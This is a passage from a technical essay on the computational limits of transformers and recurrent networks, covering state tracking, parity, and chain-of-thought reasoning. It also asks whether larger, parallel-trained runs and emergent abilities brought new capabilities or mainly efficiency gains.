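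TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input gets longer. The number of gates can grow, but no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The gates include threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. NC1, which contains all of TC0, is the class of problems that circuits can solve if their gates have at most two inputs each and their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Doubling the length adds only a few levels.

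Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 in a single pass. TC0 is a class defined by threshold circuits of constant depth. These circuits can add up a long list of numbers and carry out the other operations in a layer. A fixed number of layers therefore corresponds to a circuit of fixed depth, which gets wider as the text gets longer but not deeper.

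The proof assumes that for a text of n tokens, each number inside the transformer has a bit length proportional to log n. That is enough to identify any position in the text but not to pack a long text into one vector. This assumption is fairly realistic, since identifying one of GPT-3's 2,048 positions takes 11 bits and models typically store each number in 16 or 32. Earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation assumed unlimited precision.

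The result applies to exact answers on long enough inputs, so a large transformer may still solve short cases of a problem outside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal also suggested, more speculatively, that any architecture as parallel as the transformer must have similar limits. They called this the parallelism tradeoff. They thought the limits could be helpful if they steer training towards useful solutions, though they had no evidence for this.

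Claims that a transformer cannot solve a problem in NC1 still rest on the conjecture that NC1 is larger than TC0. Researchers widely believe this, but nobody had proved it when *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) appeared in January. AI systems have since proved other separations, including VP ≠ VNP in November (Lance Fortnow, *VP ≠ VNP*, Computational Complexity, 2026). But VP and VNP concern circuits that add and multiply numbers, and separating them does not settle whether TC0 and NC1 differ.

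### Following five objects

Following five objects as they change places is the standard example of a problem that is probably outside TC0. It is a case of state tracking, which means working out a situation from a series of updates. For example, a text might describe four swaps among objects A to E in a row, and the task would be to work out their final order.

| Swap | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
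|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D | E |
| 1 and 3 | C | B | A | D | E |
| 3 and 5 | C | B | E | D | A |
| 2 and 4 | C | D | E | B | A |
| 1 and 5 | A | D | E | B | C |

The order of the swaps matters. If the second came before the first, A would be in position 3 after both, instead of position 5. A recurrent network can store the current arrangement in its hidden state and update it with each swap it reads. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so the state can be small, and the network makes the same simple update at every step, however long the text is.

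A parallel method can merge swaps instead. The first two swaps together move the object in position 3 to position 1, the one in 5 to 3 and the one in 1 to 5. A computer can work this out without knowing where any object is, and merge the third and fourth swaps at the same time. A second round merges the two results. As in the parallel scan, the number of rounds grows logarithmically with the number of swaps, so 2,048 swaps take 11 rounds and the problem is in NC1.

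David Barrington proved in 1989 that this problem is as hard as any in NC1. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it for texts of every length. With four objects or fewer, the problem is in TC0.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) show in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that the same problem occurs within more ordinary tasks, such as following a story in which people trade coins or a Python program that swaps the values of its variables. Following a chess game is equally hard if each move gives only the starting and target squares. The usual notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier.

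The theorem is less restrictive for large models than it sounds. If a transformer needed three layers for each round of merging, 96 layers would allow 32 rounds, enough for about four billion swaps, which is longer than any real text. But training also has to find a solution that fits in the network. In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, a recurrent network with one layer learned to combine rearrangements of five objects, while transformers with a fixed number of layers did not. The transformers also had more trouble than recurrent networks with easier kinds of state tracking, so the conjectured limit is probably not the only cause.

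### Linear recurrent networks

Mamba updates a state at every token, so it might seem better suited to this task than a transformer. Merrill and colleagues proved that it has much the same limit. The update in a linear recurrent network has the form

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ

where the matrix Aₜ determines what happens to the old state. The effect of an early token on a later state depends on the product of all the matrices in between. In S4, an older state-space model, the matrix is the same at every step, so the product is a power of one matrix. In Mamba the matrix depends on the input but is diagonal, so the product consists of separate products of ordinary numbers. Constant-depth threshold circuits can compute both, which puts these networks in TC0. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) reaches the same conclusion, and adds that Mamba cannot evaluate arbitrary arithmetic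 or logical formulas if TC0 and NC1 differ.

A linear network can still track swaps if its matrices depend on the token and are not diagonal. If the state is a list of five numbers, one for each position, a matrix can swap two of them, and multiplying such matrices combines the swaps. Merrill and colleagues gave a linear network matrices of this kind, and it learned to follow five objects with one layer.

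A parallel scan can train that network too, so the tradeoff is less strict than its name suggests. The scan merges the swaps in rounds, so its depth grows slowly with the length of the text. But it has to multiply full matrices at every merge, which takes a lot of computation. Mishra and colleagues also point out that stable training requires limiting the matrices at every step to keep the state from growing out of control. They describe a design that needs less computation, in which each matrix is a product of a few reflections. A reflection reverses one direction and leaves the others unchanged, and swapping two objects is a reflection. Merrill and colleagues left open whether networks like these are practical for large language models.

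### The parity test

A simpler test of state tracking is parity, which means determining whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. It is like keeping track of whether a light is on when each 1 flips the switch. Danieli and colleagues used this test to compare their nonlinear recurrent networks, ParaGRU and ParaLSTM, with a transformer and Mamba-2. Each model had one layer, and the sequences had 100 digits. ParaGRU and ParaLSTM got every answer right, while the transformer scored 53 percent and Mamba-2 scored 51 percent, little better than guessing.

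Parity is in TC0, so the theorem does not explain this. For four digits, a circuit can use four threshold gates to test in parallel whether there are at least one, two, three and four ones. For the digits 1, 0, 1, 1, the first three gates output 1 and the last outputs 0, so there are exactly three ones. A second level of gates checks for exactly one and exactly three, and a final gate outputs 1 if either check succeeds. For 100 digits, the circuit needs 100 threshold gates and 50 checks but no extra depth.

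The failures therefore need other explanations. The transformer may have failed because the test model had no feed-forward network. Attention can calculate the share of ones by averaging, but the answer changes with every additional one. It is even for 52 ones in 100 digits and odd for 53. A feed-forward network could in principle convert the share into the right answer. Danieli and colleagues also trained each model on only 10,000 sequences and reported the best of three runs. The score of 53 percent therefore can't be extended from this small, stripped-down network to a full transformer.

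Mamba-2 fails for a different reason. A linear network can solve parity with a single number that starts at 1, if it multiplies that number by −1 whenever it reads a one:

hₜ = −hₜ₋₁ if the digit is 1, and hₜ = hₜ₋₁ if it is 0

The final number is 1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd. Mamba-2 multiplies its state only by positive numbers, so it cannot change the sign. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Grazzi and colleagues that linear networks with only positive multipliers cannot solve parity. Allowing negative multipliers removes this obstacle and still lets the network train in parallel, so Mamba-2 fails because of a design choice that parallel training does not require.

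The nonlinear networks' perfect scores are also limited evidence, because parity requires only one component of the state. Following five objects may require several components to work together, and the diagonal matrices of the ParaGRU and ParaLSTM largely prevent that within a layer.

### Writing out the steps

A transformer can recover step-by-step computation by writing out a chain of thought, because every token it writes becomes input for the next pass. It can follow the swaps by writing down the new arrangement after each one. The next step then requires only that arrangement and the next swap, so the written text serves as a hidden state. A chain of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes through all the layers, one after another. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem does not apply here because it excludes models that read their own output.

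*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) includes a proof that a short chain, one whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, stays within TC0. With two symbols and ten steps, there are only 1,024 possible chains. A circuit can examine all of them at once, check which one the model would have written, and read off its answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ten steps allow about 10⁴⁷ chains. This still counts as manageable in the theory because the number of chains grows as a fixed power of the input's length, but no computer could examine so many. A short chain may therefore still help a real model. The proof also does not establish how long a chain must be to go beyond TC0.

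In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that progress on many important problems requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. They define a problem as inherently serial if it cannot be solved even by circuits whose depth grows with a power of the logarithm of the input size. The five-object problem does not qualify, because 11 rounds of merging are enough for 2,048 swaps. A better example is Rule 110, which updates a row of cells according to eight simple rules. Nobody knows a general way to find a cell's value in a distant row without computing the rows before it, and most researchers believe that no fast parallel method exists, though this is also unproved.

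Liu and colleagues think that physical simulation, long-term planning and mathematical questions are also inherently serial. They acknowledge that this applies to the hardest cases, and that a parallel method may solve most cases in practice or give a good enough approximation. This caveat matters particularly for mathematics, because a large model probably has enough layers to solve a five-step school problem, even if it doesn't have enough for arbitrarily long calculations.

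Their empirical evidence is more directly relevant to language models. They cite a comparison by Aggarwal and Welleck on four mathematical benchmarks, in which one long chain did better than a majority vote among several short chains using the same total number of tokens. Another team found that on difficult science questions, voting stopped helping while longer chains continued to improve accuracy. These results do not rule out better ways to use parallel computation than voting, but they suggest that the extra steps themselves help, and not only the extra arithmetic.

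### The cost of generating text

A transformer loses most of its training speed when it generates text, because each new token depends on the one before. The chip processes only one new position at a time, so it must read all the weights again for every token, much as it does when training a recurrent network.

GPT-3 takes much longer to write a text than to process one of the same length in training. Its 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes and must all be read for each token it writes. With one V100 for each of the 96 layers, reading the weights in order takes about 0.39 seconds, so writing 2,048 tokens takes at least 13 minutes. In training, the forward pass over a text of that length takes about 19 seconds on the same chips, if they reach 30 percent of their peak rate.

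Splitting each layer among more chips speeds up both tasks. A company can also generate many texts at once, using each read of the weights for all of them, but no single text finishes sooner. In some systems, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one parallel pass. This shortens the wait when the drafts are good, but the large model must still make many passes in sequence.

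Recurrent networks also generate one token at a time, but their fixed-size state keeps the time per token constant. In Danieli and colleagues' tests of models with about a billion weights, the ParaGRU and ParaLSTM generated 35 to 37 tokens per second and Mamba about 27, regardless of text length, while the transformer slowed as the text grew.

Reinforcement learning brings this slow process into training. In a typical version for language models, the model writes several attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. The update can process all positions of a finished attempt in parallel, but the model must first write the attempt token by token. More chips can produce more attempts at once. According to Liu and colleagues, this reduces the random error in estimates of how well a strategy works but does not replace the steps within each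 attempt. A laboratory can avoid some waiting by training on attempts from a slightly older version of the model, but this does not make the longest attempt any faster to write.

Diffusion models can have the same limit, even though they start with random noise and refine the whole output over many steps. Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a diffusion model whose underlying network is in TC0 can solve only problems in TC0, however many steps it takes. This is because the steps converge on an answer that the network could have approximated in a constant number of steps. In one earlier language experiment, 32 steps gave about the same perplexity as 1,024. The theorem assumes an output of fixed size, so it does not show what a diffusion model can do when it writes longer and longer texts.

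### How much the limits have mattered

These limits have arguably done little harm. In the large-scale comparison by Danieli and colleagues, Mamba-2 had the lowest perplexity at every size, although it failed the parity test. Apparently, either most text requires little of the state tracking that separates these designs, or models learn approximations that work well enough.

AI's achievements in mathematics strengthen the reply. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes a week in November when AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP and of the exact exponent for matrix multiplication followed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Few tasks demand longer chains of dependent steps. If the models that produced these proofs are transformers or something similar, the limit on a single pass did not stop them.

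However, current models normally solve hard problems by writing long chains of reasoning, which frees them from that limit. The proofs therefore do not contradict the hypothesis of Liu and colleagues, and are what we would expect if difficult problems need many sequential steps and a transformer can take those steps as it writes. The limit still matters when a model must answer immediately. Otherwise, the model can generate more tokens, which takes longer and costs more.

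## Whether larger training runs brought new abilities

The models behind the AI proofs of 2026 took far more computing power to train than any model of 2017. One argument is that faster training led to such achievements by making larger runs affordable. Larger runs lowered the loss, and at a low enough loss models gained abilities that smaller ones lacked. If all of this is true, a change that only saved time eventually led to new abilities.

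### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

OpenAI's first three GPT models are the usual example because they have nearly the same design and differ mainly in scale.

| | GPT-1, 2018 | GPT-2, 2019 | GPT-3, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 117 million | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Longest text | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Training text | 5 GB of books | 40 GB of web pages | mostly web pages, some books |
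| Tokens processed | about 118 billion | perhaps 420 billion | 300 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 8.3 × 10¹⁹ | perhaps 4 × 10²¹ | 3.14 × 10²³ |
| Hardware | 8 GPUs for 30 days | not in the paper | V100s, number not published |

OpenAI calculated the GPT-1 figure from eight GPUs running for 30 days, each at 33 percent of 12 trillion operations per second. OpenAI lists the GPUs as P600s, but 12 trillion is the speed of Nvidia's much faster P6000. At six operations per weight per token, the total corresponds to about 118 billion tokens, or nearly a hundred passes through the books.

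The numbers for GPT-2 are less certain. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives neither a token count nor the hardware used. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (2026), Thomas estimates about 42 passes through the training text but calls the figure shaky. The 40 gigabytes of text hold roughly 10 billion tokens, so 42 passes would take 3.9 × 10²¹ operations, or 45 petaflop/s-days. That fits the "tens of petaflop/s-days" given for GPT-2 in the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020).

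Training compute grew about 3,800-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-3. The number of weights grew 1,500-fold and the number of tokens only 2.5-fold, so nearly all the growth in compute came from larger models. Later growth came mainly from more data. The largest Llama 3.1 model has only 2.3 times as many weights as GPT-3, but Meta trained it on fifty times as many tokens.

### What the larger models could do

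Radford and colleagues trained models of four sizes on the same web pages, the smallest equivalent to GPT-1, and tested them without further training. As model size increased, accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, rose from 46 percent to 55, 60 and 63 percent, and perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 37.5 to 17.5. These gains were large but gradual. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2 as "a direct scale-up of GPT", so the gains did not depend on a new idea.

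Brown and colleagues trained eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, each on 300 billion tokens. They mainly tested few-shot learning, a form of in-context learning in which the prompt typically contains 10 to 100 solved examples. The largest model solved every two-digit addition, 80 percent of three-digit additions and about 25 percent of four-digit ones. The next largest, with 13 billion weights, solved half of the two-digit additions and fewer than a tenth of the longer ones.

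GPT-3 had probably not memorised the answers to the three-digit additions. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of these problems and found 17. The model also often made mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

Larger models also benefited more from the examples. On LAMBADA, a fill-in-the-blank format with examples raised GPT-3's accuracy by 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. But some abilities did not depend on the last increase in size. Scores on the trivia test TriviaQA rose smoothly across all eight models, and no model could reverse the letters of a word.

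### How much of the growth came from parallelism

The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. Another Epoch AI overview, with data up to late 2025, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. However, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI.

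Training compute has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, and Epoch AI has measured three sources of that growth. The number of chips per run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40 percent of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Utilisation seems to have risen about 1.1-fold a year, but Epoch AI left it out because it had data on only 22 models.

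The analysis has no separate term for architecture, which affects growth through the other factors. Processing positions in parallel keeps more and faster chips busy, but developers still have to buy those chips.

The increase from GPT-1 to GPT-3 can be divided up in a similar way. GPT-1 took 240 chip-days. If GPT-3 ran at 30 percent of the V100's peak rate, it took about 97,000 chip-days, or 404 times as many. The V100 is about ten times as fast as the P6000, but most of that comes from half-precision arithmetic, which represents each number with 16 bits instead of 32. In single precision, the V100 does only about 16 trillion operations per second, compared with the P6000's 12 trillion. The factors are therefore roughly

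404 (chip-days) × 8 (lower precision) × 1.3 (newer chips) × 0.91 (utilisation) ≈ 3,800

OpenAI also had to split GPT-3 across GPUs, because its weights take up eleven times the memory of the larger version of the V100. It divided both the layers and the individual matrix multiplications among the GPUs. Splitting a model this way is separate from processing positions in parallel, although it works better when each chip processes many positions together.

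Most of the growth in training compute since 2020 has come from larger budgets. Epoch AI's dashboard shows training costs rising 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rising 1.49-fold, though the chip figure covers only the years since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates give 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the measured growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, extra spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth.

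Nobody appears to have measured how much of the growth depended on parallelism across positions. Measuring this would require knowing how large a run each laboratory would have attempted with the best recurrent software it could have written. The tests by Mishra and colleagues allow a rough estimate, since their fastest conventional recurrent network trained two to three times more slowly than a transformer. When compute grows fivefold a year, that difference amounts to a delay of five to eight months. The delay could have been longer with the software of 2017 or on thousands of chips.

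Laboratories can make up for slow training by running it longer, but only up to a point. Epoch AI estimates that a run longer than about nine months (90 percent interval 6 to 14 months) makes little economic sense, because a competitor could start later with better chips and methods and finish with a better model. The recurrent GPT-3 of the worked example would have taken 88 days, well within this limit. A recurrent network trained on as much text as Llama 3.1 would have taken more than three years, far beyond the limit, unless laboratories had also greatly improved recurrent networks.

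Faster training may also have encouraged laboratories to spend more. The seven smaller versions of GPT-3 together took about 516 petaflop/s-days of compute, a seventh of what the largest took. Experiments like these help a laboratory estimate whether a larger model will be worth the money. If each experiment had taken several times as long, OpenAI would have had less evidence in 2020 to justify an expensive run. This effect could be considerable, but it is even harder to measure than the direct effect of speed.

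Chips and money may have limited the largest training runs more than architecture did. Epoch AI suggests that growth slowed beyond about 10²² operations because laboratories needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, though it is not confident in this explanation. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* reports that clusters grew from 800 GPUs for a Google project in 2016 to 16,384 for the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024.

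### Abilities that appear with scale

Larger training runs clearly lower the loss. Brown and colleagues found that the loss kept falling roughly as a power of compute up to the largest GPT-3 model, with only a slight departure from the trend. It is harder to tell what a model with a lower loss can do that others cannot.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

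One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, at 13 billion weights. LaMDA, a family of transformers from Google, needed about 10²³ operations and 68 billion weights to rise above that level. The threshold differed about fivefold between two families of the same basic design, so the arithmetic task alone doesn't determine it.

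The Word in Context test is another example of how easily researchers can mistake a lack of scale for a fault in the architecture. It requires a model to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance with one example in the prompt. Brown and colleagues suspected that its design or training objective was the cause, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. But PaLM, a later Google model that also reads in only one direction, did better than chance when trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, eight times as many as GPT-3.

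Wei and colleagues expected better data to lower the scale at which new abilities appear, and it did. Meta's LLaMA-13B, which was trained on more and better-filtered text than GPT-3, scored higher on the MMLU knowledge test despite having less than a tenth as many weights and using less compute. Parallel training is therefore only one of several ways to make an ability affordable for a laboratory.

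The survey covers only transformers, so it does not show whether recurrent networks would reach these thresholds or whether they would need more compute to do so.

### The metric objection

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the sudden jumps come largely from how researchers score the tests. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument, an all-or-nothing score can jump while the probabilities the model gives to the right tokens rise smoothly.

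Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p¹⁰. Equal improvements in p then have very unequal effects:

| Accuracy per token | All ten tokens correct |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 10.7% |
| 0.95 | 59.9% |

A researcher who looks only at the right-hand column sees almost no change over the first two rows, then an ability appear suddenly in the last. Measured per token, the same improvement is an unremarkable rise from 0.80 to 0.95.

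The same calculation applies to GPT-3's addition results. If a three-digit sum requires three correct digits, a score of 80 percent corresponds to 93 percent accuracy per digit, and the smaller model's score of less than 10 percent corresponds to less than 46 percent. Accuracy per digit therefore at least doubled while compute grew about 14-fold. This calculation is rough, since digits are not independent and a token can contain several of them. The improvement per digit is much less dramatic than the jump from under 10 to 80 percent, but it is still large enough to need explaining.

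*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, gives a more general version. If an underlying score rises smoothly with the logarithm of scale but a test counts only scores above a pass mark, the test result can jump from 0 to 1 at a single scale. Averaging easy and hard questions together can also create an apparent threshold.

Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that on six of their emergent tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved in small models while the usual scores stayed near chance. They argued that strict scoring could not be the whole explanation, because thresholds also appeared in multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to pick one option. But multiple-choice accuracy is also a discontinuous score, because it does not change until the model rates the right option above the others.

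The objection is mainly about whether abilities arrive suddenly and whether researchers can predict them, not whether larger models do better. A model that gets 80 percent of sums right is far more useful than one that gets 5 percent right, even if the underlying improvement was smooth. That usefulness matters more than how smoothly the models improved when deciding whether large training runs brought new abilities.

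### Thresholds in the loss

The best reply to Schaeffer and colleagues compares models by loss instead of size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested each model repeatedly during training on twelve sets of tasks. Models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of their size or how much text they had processed.

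On eight of the twelve tests, performance improved from the start. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the school mathematics test GSM8K in English and Chinese. The researchers also trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion weights, on up to 500 billion tokens, and these stayed close to guessing on the same four tests.

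To answer the metric objection, Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with continuous measures. One was the probability the model gave to the correct option, which also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. With four options, a model that gives each a probability of 25 percent has a Brier score of

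(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

A lower Brier score is better. The models' scores improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, which a model can reach without learning any answers. If it puts 70 percent on one of the four options at random and 10 percent on each of the others, its average score is 1.02. If it becomes less confident and puts 25 percent on each, its score falls to 0.75. Smooth progress on a continuous measure can therefore be misleading too.

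This is good evidence that some tests have a real threshold, although performance changes slope there rather than leaping. The figure of 2.2 applies only to models with the same tokenizer and mix of training text, because both affect the loss. Du and colleagues also tested only transformers, which matters here because recurrent networks and transformers with equal loss can differ greatly in recall.

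Mamba-2 provides a partial test. It nearly matched the transformer on MMLU after longer training, so a recurrent network can evidently acquire this ability too, even if later.

Later work has shifted from the shape of the curves to what changes inside the models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews the dispute and describes a rival explanation in which models pass tests of supposedly emergent abilities by learning from the examples in the prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly suggests that some of these abilities combine memory, knowledge of language and the ability to infer a task from examples. If so, larger models may be getting better at one general skill instead of gaining many separate ones.

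However, in-context learning cannot easily explain all of Du and colleagues' results. They put examples in the prompt for both MMLU and the reading test RACE, yet scores on RACE improved from the beginning. They suspect that MMLU has a threshold because its questions are harder.

Sudden changes also happen in small models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that the vocabulary small transformers produce shifts abruptly during training, in ways that the ordinary loss curve does not show. The induction heads that Olsson and colleagues studied also form within a short period, even in small models. An abrupt change alone is therefore weak evidence that an ability needs large scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a jump persists when the metric, prompt or selection of questions changes, and whether researchers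 can find a mechanism behind it. Few reported abilities have passed all of these checks.

More recent abilities also depend less on the size of pretraining runs. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, the leading score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without this kind of reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. Reasoning models learn partly from attempts they write one token at a time, so parallelism across positions contributes less to their training.

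### Cause or condition

Parallel training is best described as a condition for these abilities, because it does not affect what a finished model can do. In a linear recurrent network, a parallel scan and a step-by-step program compute the same states, apart from rounding errors. Training with either should produce an equally capable model, with only the training time differing. Attention is a cause in a much stronger sense, since a hybrid model cannot look up items in its context without attention's keys and values.

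If nobody could have trained a model without parallelism, then parallelism helps to explain why the model exists. So do half-precision arithmetic, splitting models across chips and OpenAI's budget in the case of GPT-3, which needed all of these to exist in 2020. It therefore makes little sense to credit the model's whole ability to parallelism alone.

If recurrent training is two to three times slower and a laboratory's budget is fixed, relying on it would have delayed the ability by roughly two to three years, the time it would take chips that improve 1.49-fold a year to make up the difference. A laboratory willing to spend more could have shortened the delay. A delay of this length fits an efficiency gain better than a new capability.

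The delay is longer if transformers also learn more from each operation. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, a transformer reaches a loss of 3.2 with 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, while an LSTM needs 10²². If some ability appeared at that loss, the compute used to train GPT-1 in 2018 would have been enough for a transformer to gain it, but an LSTM would have needed 120 times as much. OpenAI used about thirty times the LSTM's requirement to train GPT-3 two years later, so an LSTM could also have gained the ability by 2020. The example relies on an extrapolated curve, but it shows that the same innovation can look like a new capability in one year and an efficiency gain a few years later.

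Parallel training can still count as a capability innovation if recurrent training had no realistic way to reach the same result. The best candidate for such a case is the three-year recurrent run on as much text as Llama 3.1. But nobody has identified an ability that requires a run of that size and would also appear in a recurrent network at the same loss. Without such an example, the claim that parallel training made a particular ability possible remains an inference from training times.
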